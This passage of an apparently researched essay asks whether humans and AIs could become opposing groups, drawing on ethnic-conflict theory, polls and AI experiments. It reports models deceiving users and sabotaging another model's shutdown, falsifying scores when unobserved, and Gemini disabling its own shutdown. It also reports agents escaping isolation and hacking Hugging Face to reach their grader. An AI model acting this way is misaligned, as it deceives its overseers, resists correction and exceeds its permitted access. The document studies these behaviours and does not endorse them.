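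It is less clear that this is group loyalty. A model that favoured its own kind might be expected to like its own writing best. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed 21,828 of the models' choices and found no sign of that. Models preferred their own product descriptions to human ones 78.8 per cent of the time, and other models' descriptions to human ones 77.5 per cent of the time. Across all three kinds of item the difference was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the analysis would very probably have detected a real difference of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a business interest in the answer, but the analysis uses public data that anyone can check.

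This counts against loyalty to one's own model, but not against loyalty to AIs in general, which would also make each model like other models' text. A better reason to doubt that general loyalty is that a human seller who uses an AI to write an advertisement gets the advantage, while an AI that wrote like a human seller would lose it. Similarly, Hill shopkeepers who gave a discount to anyone with a Hill accent, including River people who had picked one up, would be favouring an accent rather than their own people.

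Responding to a critic in *Reply to Yu et al*, the same team (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the models may be reacting to a style, which makes the product itself seem better. The team adds that the harm to humans is the same either way. That is true, but it concerns whether humans lose out, not whether AIs see themselves as a group.

Other research that Żatuchin reviewed mostly supports the explanation based on style. Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to text they could predict more easily, whoever had written it. When Yang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of equally good answers, eight leaned towards their own answers and nine leaned against them. However, Chae and colleagues found that merely labelling an answer as the model's own changed its score.

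### Experiments that label AIs and humans

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested labels directly. They gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers then counted how often a model dropped its own answer for the wrong one.

| Who gave the wrong answer | How often the model adopted it |
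|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Members of the model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% |
| Models from its own family | 16.4% |
| GPT models, as an outside family | 6.9% |

The label "AI assistant" raised conformity by about four points, while the label "human" made no statistically significant difference. So the models leaned slightly towards AIs without turning against people. Dividing the participants into arbitrary blue and green groups had a much bigger effect than labelling them as AIs or humans, since models largely stopped following participants of the other colour.

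People react far more strongly to such labels. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, which Soffer and her co-authors adapted, conformity to a wrong answer rose from 32 to 58 per cent when the answer came from a person's own group and fell to 8 per cent when the answer came from the opposing group.

Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to humans may stop them from discounting human answers. Alternatively, the models may already assume that unlabelled participants are human. When the researchers told the models to reason before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority halved and most effects of group labels disappeared. Agents that reason before they act should therefore show less of this bias than the table shows.

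Any favouritism among agents may also depend on what they have seen others do. For *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) created about 4,400 small societies of agents, using 18 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents had arbitrary group labels and played ten rounds of a game in which they shared out points. They favoured their own group because they had watched its members favour each other. When Chen gave agents invented histories in which everyone treated both groups equally, the favouritism nearly vanished. When the histories showed an agent's own group favouring the other group, the agent also favoured the other group.

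That is closer to following local custom than to ethnic loyalty. It also means AIs could learn to favour other AIs by working among AIs that already do, without any developer training them to.

Protecting other AIs from shutdown is the AI behaviour that looks most like loyalty. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports on eight leading models whose assigned task, if done faithfully, would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight sometimes deceived their users or interfered with the shutdown, although nobody had asked them to protect the other model. They did so more often for models that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99 per cent.

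A replication the same year, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, replaced the AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score. The four models tested protected the employee about as much as they protected an AI. With about 50 runs in each condition, a gap of up to roughly 20 percentage points on any one task could be chance, so a modest preference for AIs remains possible. But the simplest reading is that models protect whoever has worked well with them, and that this ties them to humans as well as to other AIs.

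### Comparing shares and objecting

Protecting another model is different from complaining about one's own share. The closest thing to a complaint in these experiments came from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, which openly refused tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Haiku called the shutdown "unethical" and argued that the other model deserved an appeals process first.

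This is at least an objection to people treating an AI unfairly, and unfair treatment predicted support for violence better than relative poverty did in the African surveys. But Claude did not compare AIs with humans. Given the replication's result, a model might well object in the same terms if an employee were sacked.

Models sometimes resist their own shutdown too. According to Kahn, Google's Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of runs when another model was present, compared with 1 per cent when it was alone. A smaller Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, reasoned that its peer would otherwise "lose its partner". Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research that traced earlier cases of self-protection largely to prompts stressing the importance of the model's goal. The behaviour almost disappeared without that wording. No model in these cases resisted because it thought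 human ownership of compute was unfair.

Asking models whether they want rights or compute of their own would produce only weak evidence. A language model learns from human writing, including much fiction about resentful machines, and its developer then trains it towards some answers and away from others. Suppose a developer trained one copy of a model to say that it is content and another to say that it is exploited. Researchers who interviewed both copies would learn which training each had received and very little else.

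In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic says it will try to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a model) even of models it no longer offers. Kahn suggests that this might teach Claude that preventing deletion is an important goal. If so, when Claude objects to the deletion of another model, it may be repeating a value it took from the constitution.

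Human survey answers also reflect upbringing, and a Hill farmer's sense of injustice is no less real because his mother taught it to him. But River officials cannot go back and change how he was raised. They can frighten him into silence, but he will still know what he thinks. A developer can change both what a model says and whatever lies behind it, and an outsider cannot easily tell which has changed.

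Choices in which a model gave something up would be better evidence of grievance than its statements. If a model repeatedly sacrificed success on a task for better treatment, however researchers described the situation, its behaviour would be hard to dismiss as the repetition of a learned phrase. Training could still have produced the preference, but a trained preference that reliably governs behaviour is enough to cause conflict.

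### Training AIs to be content

If a developer trained its models to be content with owning nothing, the training might remove their grievance or only stop them from expressing it. On Cederman's account, a grievance exists in people's perceptions, not in the inequality itself, so an AI that really did not mind would have no grievance, however large the inequality. Whether it would be right to make such an AI is a separate question from whether it would rebel.

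Training might remove AIs' complaints without removing any underlying grievance. In the peer-preservation experiments, some models graded another model honestly when they thought people were watching, but falsified its scores when they thought nobody was. Their good behaviour under observation was therefore a poor guide to how they would behave unobserved.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* contains a more direct warning that misbehaviour can change form during training without becoming less common. It follows the model OLMo-3-7B through three stages of training after its initial learning from text. The combined rate of misbehaviour on another model's behalf stayed between about 15 and 18 per cent throughout, but the model made fewer attempts to copy the other model to safety and more often complied only when watched. A developer who had checked only for copying would have thought the problem was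 going away. This evidence comes from one small model, and the training was probably not aimed at this behaviour, so it shows only that such a shift can happen.

AIs' contentment also might not last, because anyone who retrained a downloadable model could teach the copy to say it is discontented, and perhaps to act on that discontent.

### Blame and divided loyalties

AIs that objected to their position would still need a reason to blame humans in general rather than the people and companies more obviously responsible. Developers decide how to train and run their models, five companies own most of the compute, and legislators in four American states wrote the laws against AI personhood. Most people had no say in these decisions, and AIs with access to the news would have evidence of that.

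A little evidence suggests that AI agents do not spread blame across a group. When a member of a group misbehaved in Chen's experiments, agents gave less to that member but did not punish the others. Those groups had existed for only ten rounds, though, and had no history of inequality. Collective blame among humans often takes generations of stories to build up. AIs could acquire such stories much faster, since a developer or another agent can supply the text.

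AIs also have ties to humans. An agent works for a particular user, on a system that a particular company controls, and often against another AI, as when one agent bargains for a buyer and another for the seller. Training is the part of an AI's history that most resembles an upbringing, and developers use it to teach their models to serve these people.

AIs may also be divided by developer. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, models followed a wrong majority less often when it consisted of GPT models (6.9 per cent) than when it consisted of humans (11.8 per cent). They treated another company's AIs more like outsiders than they treated people. GPT was the outside family in every case, so the result may be partly specific to GPT. Żatuchin also cites Awuni and colleagues, who found that models rated answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher, even when no model rated its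 own answers.

These ties are probably weakest where agents deal mostly with other agents and rarely hear from a person, which is an increasingly common way to use them.

### Organising without owning anything

AIs can organise. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them took part in hacking another company, Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Soffer and colleagues, the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective".

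The agents seem to have mostly avoided Olson's free-rider problem. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks by running experiments for the others' benefit. This may be because OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents in certain situations. If so, developers who train agents to work well in teams may be unintentionally removing one of the main obstacles to rebellion.

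The two views of inequality within groups lead to different predictions about AIs. Siroky and Hechter, and Houle and Bodea, argue that a group is more likely to act together when its members are equally poor. AIs would be as equal as a group can be, because none of them owns anything. On Esteban and Ray's account, however, AIs would have nobody to fund a fight, because they have no earnings to donate. Recruits would be very cheap, because an AI gives up no wages by joining, but each one would still need compute to run.

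The Hugging Face incident suggests that what agents can use matters as well as what they own. OpenAI had given its agents budgets of different sizes, which limited how long they could run. Agents with large budgets did much of the coordinating, and they sought out agents that had nearly used up theirs to run the riskiest experiments, since those had the least left to lose. This resembles Esteban and Ray's division between rich members who pay and poor members who fight, even though none of the agents owned anything.

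The agents' budgets came from OpenAI. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process stopped them. AIs would struggle to sustain a rebellion with resources that humans can take back. In this respect they resemble the subordinate groups in Vogt's ranked systems, which may have strong reasons to rebel but lack the means. That would change if AIs stole compute or if some humans paid for it on their behalf.

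Whether AIs would expect to gain from a revolution is harder to judge. These agents wanted something small, a pass mark on a test, and an agent that will stop running when its task ends has little to gain from a revolution. But some of them kept working for the others when their own chances had nearly gone, so a short life may not deter them much.

### Conflict without grievance

The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not seem to have been protesting. Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the reasons that 100 of them gave for joining. Ninety-seven wanted access to or information about the program that would score their work, and 21 wanted to help their peers. None of the seven categories concerned how humans treat AIs. The researchers had little time to check the sorting, so they may have missed a few complaints. Still, it is clear enough that the main motive was to find another way to pass,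 since many of the agents had been set tasks that were impossible to do as instructed.

Salib and Goldstein expect more conflict over differing goals as AIs become more capable. If an AI shares 40 per cent of a company's goals, the company would do better to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI has a strong reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once the company has shut it down or retrained it. Neither side needs to resent the other for this to happen. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between the two sides.

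A single AI could come into conflict with its owner without meeting most of the five conditions for an aggrieved group. It need not regard other AIs as its people or blame anyone. It could take compute only because compute helps with its task, while being content to own nothing. Training it to accept its position would therefore not help, though training it to share its owner's goals might.

If AIs act from grievance, their behaviour should get worse when they learn how much less they have than humans, whereas if they act because goals conflict, it should get worse when somebody blocks a goal or the goal matters more to them. The DeepMind research fits the second pattern, since self-protection depended on how strongly the prompt stressed the goal. To test for grievance in the same way, researchers could tell agents how rights and compute are distributed and change nothing else.

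In practice, grievances and goals could be hard to tell apart. Training might give an AI the goal of fair treatment for AIs, and then its grievance would be one of its goals. An AI with a different aim could also find it useful to complain of injustice, because this might win over other agents or sympathetic humans. Collier distrusted human rebels' talk of grievances for much the same reason.

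## Whether humans would see AIs as the group to blame

Humans hold the legal rights, and a few of them control the compute, so they are the privileged group. They could still start a conflict, because in Stewart's account a privileged group may fight when it fears losing its position. Humans might turn on AIs that own nothing if enough people expected to lose their work, status or control to them.

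Brill shows why a privileged group might attack first. Suppose River people are sure they would win a fight today but expect only an even chance in twenty years, because Hill children have started going to better schools. If River people value their present position at 100 and would lose 30 in any fight, fighting now leaves them with 70. Fighting in twenty years would leave them with only 20 on average (half of 100, minus 30). Hill people could promise never to use their new strength, but River people cannot hold the next generation to that promise. Peace would still be better for River people if they expected Hill people to settle for equality and leave them a share worth 75. Whether they attack therefore depends largely on how far they expect their position to fall.

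Someone who thinks AIs will be harder to switch off in ten years could reason in the same way. But humans need violence less than River people do, because a government can ban a system, or its owner can shut it down, without a fight. An attack by the privileged side would probably be a harsh law, or sabotage by people who think the law has failed them.

### What Americans fear losing

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought it was developing too fast.

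Other polls had similar results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The ratio was more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

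People fear losing control as well as work. In an October poll described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it.

Fear of extinction is harder to measure. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. He concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. When the October poll asked how large the risk of extinction was, 33 per cent called it high.

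These are mostly fears for society. In the October poll, 50 per cent of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 49 per cent said it was bad. The distinction matters because, in Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen's data, people who expected to become poorer themselves were more motivated to take part in violence.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one country. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid for the future. A privileged group's fear of decline might explain this pattern, but so might differences between rich and poor countries in news media and kinds of work.

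### Lost jobs, real and perceived

The evidence on whether AI has cost young people jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

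Far more people fear losing a job to AI than have lost one. In Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53 per cent of respondents worried that AI would put them or someone in their household out of work, with little difference by age, gender or education. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had already lost a job to AI, though Axios notes that research suggests the actual share is smaller.

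The two are compatible, because many people can know of the same lost job. If each respondent was thinking of 50 workers, including themselves, and losses fell at random, AI would need to have replaced only about 0.6 per cent of workers for 27 per cent of respondents to know of at least one case. People who have lost a job themselves seem less inclined to suspect AI. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* reports that in the summer of 2025, 73 per cent of Americans who had lost a job in the past year said AI had nothing to do with it, and 13 per cent said it had played a part. The survey included only 139 such people, and AI has improved a great deal since.

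A grievance can grow from a mistaken belief about jobs as well as from a correct one. In southern Tanzania, people rioted over a pipeline, though all they had lost to it were gains they had hoped for.

### Whom people hold responsible

The evidence on whether people would blame AIs is indirect, because pollsters have mostly asked what people fear from AI and whom they trust to manage it.

The closest evidence comes from the polling firm Blue Rose Research's slides, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026). In March, 55 per cent of respondents agreed that tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates, while 24 per cent preferred to let the companies profit as much as the market allows. Even among Donald Trump's voters, the first view led by 46 to 30 per cent. When asked who should pay for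 a programme to protect workers, 49 per cent chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27 per cent chose a tax on people with more than $50 million.

These answers suggest that people hold companies more responsible than the rich in general. They provide little evidence about whether people also blame AIs, because none of the questions offered that answer. The question about responsibility also combined two opinions, on profits and on liability. The firm used online panels, which can be less representative than random samples. The same slides also include tests of campaign messages for Democrats.

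Many people also fault the government. Blue Rose Research found that 79 per cent worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. Labow reports that 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. According to CBS News, most Americans doubt that government policy will ensure that AI is used appropriately. Gallup finds that most also have little or no trust in businesses' use of AI.

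Two people interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* show the difference between blame and fear. A science teacher in Utah blamed the president for letting companies "do whatever they want". A truck driver in Minnesota pictured self-driving trucks running up and down his motorway day and night, but did not blame anyone.

Politicians can name a group to blame when people lack one. In one script in the Blue Rose slides, the speaker accuses large corporations of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits, then says of the other side, "They work for the bots. We work for you." That line shifts the complaint from rich companies to humans who have sided with machines.

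Owners might welcome blame shifting to AIs. In Esteban and Ray's model, the rich may fund an ethnic conflict to prevent a class conflict, and an employer who has dismissed 500 people would surely prefer them to be angry at software than at the company. The companies that sell AI have much less reason to encourage this, because hostility to their product would drive away customers.

### Protests and attacks

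Protesters have mostly targeted companies and buildings. In March 2026, according to Reuters, demonstrators rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and marched to the office of xAI, another developer, to demand a pause in AI development. Police have arrested members of the campaign group Stop AI for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. After an expelled founder of Stop AI disappeared in late 2025, the group warned OpenAI and the police that he might attack the company. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed.

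Other incidents have been more destructive or threatening. In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that protesters had ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. The same month, Gliha and Freeman (2026) described threats against local officials and arrests at public meetings in the United States in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*.

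It is hard to tell from these targets whom the protesters blame. A data centre belongs to a company, but it is also the only place where anyone can physically attack an AI, so "burn the data centres" could express hatred of the company or of the AI. Many opponents of data centres have more ordinary complaints, such as noise, water use and electricity bills, and would object just as strongly to an aluminium smelter.

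Clearer signs of hostility to machines themselves are mostly minor. People have vandalised security robots, self-driving cars and hitchBOT, a hitch-hiking robot. In 2025 "clanker", a Star Wars insult for robots, came into wide use for AI systems generally. A slur marks its targets as a group, which is a step towards a social division, but people often seem to use "clanker" as a joke.

Violence over AI might also strengthen existing divisions instead of creating a new one. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article from the extremism research network GNET, distinguishes extremists whose whole aim is to destroy technology from those, such as ecofascists and some anarchists, who add anger at technology to another cause. The article also cites a 2026 study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence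 among American adults. This association does not show that the fear came first, since people who already favour violence may fear more things.

### Owners against everyone else

Siroky and Hechter expect class conflict where inequality within groups is high and inequality between them is low. The human/AI line does not fit their categories neatly, because AIs earn nothing. But for the same reason, replacing workers with AIs increases inequality only among humans. Take an invented firm that replaces ten workers with AI agents and pays a compute company to run them:

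| Yearly income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten workers, together | 300 | 0 |
| The firm's owner | 100 | 350 |
| The compute company's owner | 0 | 50 |
| The AI agents | 0 | 0 |

Total income is 400 in both years, and humans receive all of it. AIs now do the workers' jobs, but the income the workers lost went to two other people. If the workers organise against whoever gained, they should oppose the owners. They would have no economic reason to treat all humans as one side, since the owners did very well out of the change.

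Opinion data give this prediction some support. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a survey of more than 7,300 adults in which people expected AI to grow the economy but not jobs. Modern CEO, a business column, describes a poll by the non-profit Just Capital in which 94 per cent of investors and 90 per cent of corporate leaders, but only 66 per cent of the public, expected AI to be good for society within five years. The public was less optimistic than the other two groups, as predicted, though most people in all three were optimistic. The public's optimism contrasts sharply with the surveys Roser collected.

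Ownership may not divide people cleanly into those who gain from AI and those who lose. In Blue Rose Research's survey, 28 per cent of Americans owned stocks or bonds and 38 per cent had a retirement or investment account, so many of those who could lose work to AI also own a little of the companies that would gain. In the October poll, people at different income levels were about equally likely to see a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. If class already shaped opinion on AI, poorer people would presumably be more likely to see that risk.

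Party makes a much larger difference, especially to worries about inequality:

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide for themselves | 68% | 55% | 13 points |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
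| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 points |

The first row comes from Pew, the fourth from AP-NORC and the others from the October poll. The parties differ most over greater inequality, the worry that best fits a conflict between owners and everyone else. They differ less than half as much over losing the ability to decide for oneself, a worry that could apply to any human. This is some evidence against the prediction of class conflict, because a movement against the owners would have to win over people who do not see inequality as the problem.

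### If humans in general lose influence

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to expect losses for nearly all humans. They argue that AI could take influence away from people without any AI seizing power:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers, for example, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
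2. AIs replace people in these roles bit by bit, wherever they are cheaper or better. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind competitors who do.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to look after them. A state that lives on taxes on AI profits can afford to ignore its citizens.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others, because economic power shapes politics and culture. Votes and consumer choices then have less and less effect.

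If this is right, owners could eventually lose influence too. A chief executive who lets AIs make every important decision, because rival firms do the same, would keep legal title to the company but have little control over it. Owners and former workers would then both have lost influence, and a division between humans and AIs would make more sense than one between classes.

The argument is stronger on how ordinary people could lose influence than on how owners could. Owners can keep the power to replace their AIs, and competition might not force all of them to give it up. Owners would also gain long before they lost anything, so they could first go through a period of conflict with everyone else.

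Even if all humans shared the losses, they might not blame AIs. In this argument, nobody is a villain, because each step follows from someone's sensible decision to use a cheaper tool. Many people might never connect the changes, or might blame whichever government was in office.

Disempowerment would also weaken people's ability to resist. Strikes can't put pressure on an employer who needs no workers, and a government with automated police has less to fear from crowds. Humans would begin to resemble the subordinate groups in Vogt's ranked systems. If so, human violence against AIs or their owners would be most likely fairly early, when people expect to lose power but employers and armies still depend on them.

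### Signs that the human/AI line had become dominant

To be the dominant cleavage, the human/AI line would have to predict how people vote, organise and fight better than party, class or nation does. It is a long way from that. Blue Rose Research's respondents ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other in the past year. Several changes would be evidence of a shift:

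- **Party.** Voters would desert their usual party over AI, and Democrats and Republicans would back the same candidates for that reason. Agreement in polls is much weaker evidence because it costs nothing.
- **Class.** Investors and dismissed workers would campaign together against the use of AIs, with the investors giving up profits to do so.
- **Nation.** People would accept limits on their own country's AI even if a rival country gained from them. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans think it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half say the same about competing with China. But the poll did not make them choose between the two.
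- **Targets.** Attackers would choose AIs regardless of who owned them, including a free model run by a charity, and would treat humans who defended AIs as traitors.

Researchers could also separate the explanations with an experiment, telling some people that a firm had replaced its staff with AIs and others that it had replaced them with workers abroad. Half of each group would read that the owner kept the savings, and half that the former staff received them. If people object mainly to the owner keeping the money, whoever does the work, the division is between owners and everyone else. If they resent foreign workers as much as AIs, nationality or the loss of work itself probably matters more. The results would point to a division between humans and AIs only if people remained angrier about AIs than about foreign workers even when the former staff received all the savings.

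## Whether more equal shares would reduce the danger

If inequality between groups helps cause conflict, reducing that inequality ought to help prevent it. But a policy that gives more to one group often takes something from another, and privileged groups sometimes fight when they expect to lose out. Governments have tried many ways to reduce inequality between human groups, with mixed results. Nobody has yet given AIs property of their own, so the case for doing so rests on theory.

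### Power-sharing, quotas and recognition

Stewart, Brown and Langer (2007), in *Policies towards Horizontal Inequalities*, sort the remedies by how openly they deal with groups:

| | Names the groups | Helps poorer groups without naming them | Tries to make group lines matter less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | Reserved seats in parliament | Votes that need a two-thirds majority | Bans on ethnic parties |
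| Jobs and education | Quotas | Extra spending on poor regions | Incentives for mixed businesses |
| Culture | Recognition of minority languages | No state religion | A shared national identity |

Quotas can work quickly, but officials have to record who belongs to which group, which reinforces the division between groups. Regional spending avoids this but misses people who live outside their group's home region. In Ghana, for example, more than 30 per cent of the northern peoples live in the south. Stewart and colleagues therefore prefer policies that do not name groups, where these are effective, and want time limits on policies that do.

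They think lasting peace requires every major group to have a share in power. Some countries guarantee this formally. In Lebanon the three top offices go to a Maronite Christian, a Sunni Muslim and a Shia Muslim. India reserves about 15 per cent of parliamentary seats for candidates from the Scheduled Castes, once known as untouchables. Voters of every caste choose between these candidates, so the candidates need support from outside their own group. Informal arrangements are more flexible, but a new ruler can drop them, as Houphouët-Boigny's successors did in Côte d'Ivoire.

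Cultural recognition is usually the cheapest remedy. Singapore conducts government business in English but made Malay, a minority language, its national language. Ghana's government helps Muslims make the pilgrimage to Mecca.

Economic gaps are harder to close. UNDP's *Can horizontal inequalities be overcome* reports that scholarships, quotas and loans in countries such as Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand have mostly helped a little without removing the inequalities. Northern Ireland did better, with the ratio of Catholics to Protestants in higher education rising from 0.39 to 0.81 between the late 1970s and the late 1990s. FEPS's *What horizontal inequalities are and why they matter* cites Northern Ireland as an example of how such policies can end a conflict. But the violence continued for most of those two decades, and the 1998 peace agreement also created a power-sharing government, so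 narrower gaps were probably not enough alone.

These policies can also backfire. Privileged groups often think they earned their lead by working harder, so they see any correction as unjust. Stewart and her co-authors believe that attempts to reduce inequality contributed to conflict in Sri Lanka and Fiji. CRISE's *Combating horizontal inequalities through affirmative action* (2010) recommends building political agreement first, then setting achievable targets with deadlines.

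### Malaysia after the 1969 riots

In Malaysia, the poorer group was the majority and held most of the political power. Malays and other indigenous peoples, known as Bumiputera, make up roughly two-thirds of the population. Under British rule, most Malays remained subsistence farmers, while Chinese migrants came to dominate the domestic economy. In May 1969, shortly after a general election, anti-Chinese riots broke out in Kuala Lumpur.

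The government responded in 1971 with the New Economic Policy. It aimed to reduce poverty in every group and to end "the identification of race with economic function", so that farming would no longer be associated with Malays and trade with Chinese. It set a target of 30 per cent Bumiputera ownership of company capital, reserved 95 per cent of new land for Malays, introduced quotas in public education and offered Malays cheaper credit.

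Stewart and colleagues report these changes:

| Bumiputera position | 1970 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Average income as a share of average Chinese income | 42% | 57% |
| Ratio of share ownership | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Share of registered professionals | 8% | 47% |

The ethnic distribution of jobs changed far more than the gap in incomes. The average Chinese income was about 2.4 times the average Bumiputera income in 1970 and still about 1.75 times in 1999. The gap narrowed most in the first ten years. Bumiputera share ownership remained well below the 30 per cent target.

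The policy did not obviously harm the economy, which grew quickly, and inequality among Malays fell in the decade when the policy was most effective. Other groups bore most of the harm. Reserving 95 per cent of new land for Malays left 5 per cent for about a third of the population. A Chinese student who lost a university place to a quota had reason to feel that the government had treated her unfairly, and in African surveys that kind of grievance predicted support for violence.

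Some businesses also evaded the rules through "Ali Baba" arrangements, in which a well-connected Malay partner ("Ali") obtained the licence and a Chinese entrepreneur ("Baba") ran the firm. More recent research found that the policy also produced genuine partnerships among small and medium-sized businesses.

It is hard to say how much the narrower gap contributed to peace. Malays already controlled the government, which on Stewart's theory made them unlikely to rebel. The ruling coalition included Chinese and Indian parties, and the state restricted political opposition. Rapid growth also let the government raise the Malay share without making the Chinese poorer than before. Sri Lanka's majority, like the Malays, was the poorer group and introduced quotas, but the country had a long civil war.

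Which group gains may matter as much as how far the gap closes. This could explain why Malaysia's experience also seems to conflict with the Indonesian evidence, in which riots were deadlier where Muslims and Christians were economically similar. The explanation given for Indonesia was that a prosperous majority felt threatened by a successful minority. In Malaysia the majority was poor, so raising its income reduced the grievance of the group large enough to riot.

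### Whether including groups in government prevents war

Several statistical studies support power-sharing. Stewart and colleagues cite Marta Reynal-Querol's finding that countries with proportional representation, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes, were less prone to conflict. Kristin Bakke and Erik Wibbels found that conflict in federal countries was less likely when the same party governed both the country and the region. Dawn Brancati linked decentralisation to less communal and separatist violence, but it also encouraged regional parties, which partly offset the benefit.

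These results share a weakness with the evidence on exclusion, which is that governments choose whom to include. Suppose calm groups have a 1 per cent chance of rebelling each year and restless groups a 4 per cent chance, and that a share in power halves the risk for either. What a researcher sees then depends on the government's choice:

| Groups the government includes | Risk among included groups | Risk among excluded groups | Apparent effect of inclusion |
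|---|---|---|---|
| Only the restless ones | 2% | 1% | Doubles the risk |
| Only the calm ones | 0.5% | 4% | Cuts the risk by seven-eighths |

Inclusion halves the risk in both rows, but neither comparison shows this reduction. Controlling for a group's past conflicts helps only if those conflicts reveal everything the government knew about how dangerous the group was.

Studying electoral rules partly avoids the problem, because a rule such as proportional representation applies to every group. But countries choose their rules too. Those whose groups already trust each other may find it easier to agree on sharing power, which would make power-sharing look better than it is. Others, such as Bosnia, adopt it because they have just had a war, which makes it look worse than it is.

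The evidence still favours inclusion, because the link between exclusion and war appeared in several datasets and exclusion often came before the fighting. The size of the benefit is much less certain.

### Why humans and AIs might both attack

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs wealth rather than a share in government. Their argument is about AIs that have their own goals, plan strategically, and are too strong for humans to control reliably but not strong enough to defeat humans without risk.

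They treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. AIs attack by doing whatever would stop humans from pursuing their own goals. In the table, the AIs' payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

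If AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order reflects the assumptions that the winner takes whatever survives, that fighting destroys wealth, and that whoever strikes first has an advantage. The result depends heavily on the first-strike advantage. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, neither side would want to attack while the other held back, and peace could last. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to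 escape.

Current law contributes to the dilemma because the police and courts would side with an owner who wanted to delete or retrain an AI. An AI that wanted to resist its owner would therefore have reason to treat the government, and perhaps everyone else, as an opponent. The company benefits from replacing the AI, while the public bears much of the risk. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

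These AIs would attack because humans stand in the way of their goals, not out of resentment. Giving them property would therefore reduce the danger only if it meant they gained more from peace, whether or not it made them feel more fairly treated.

### Why a right not to be harmed would do little

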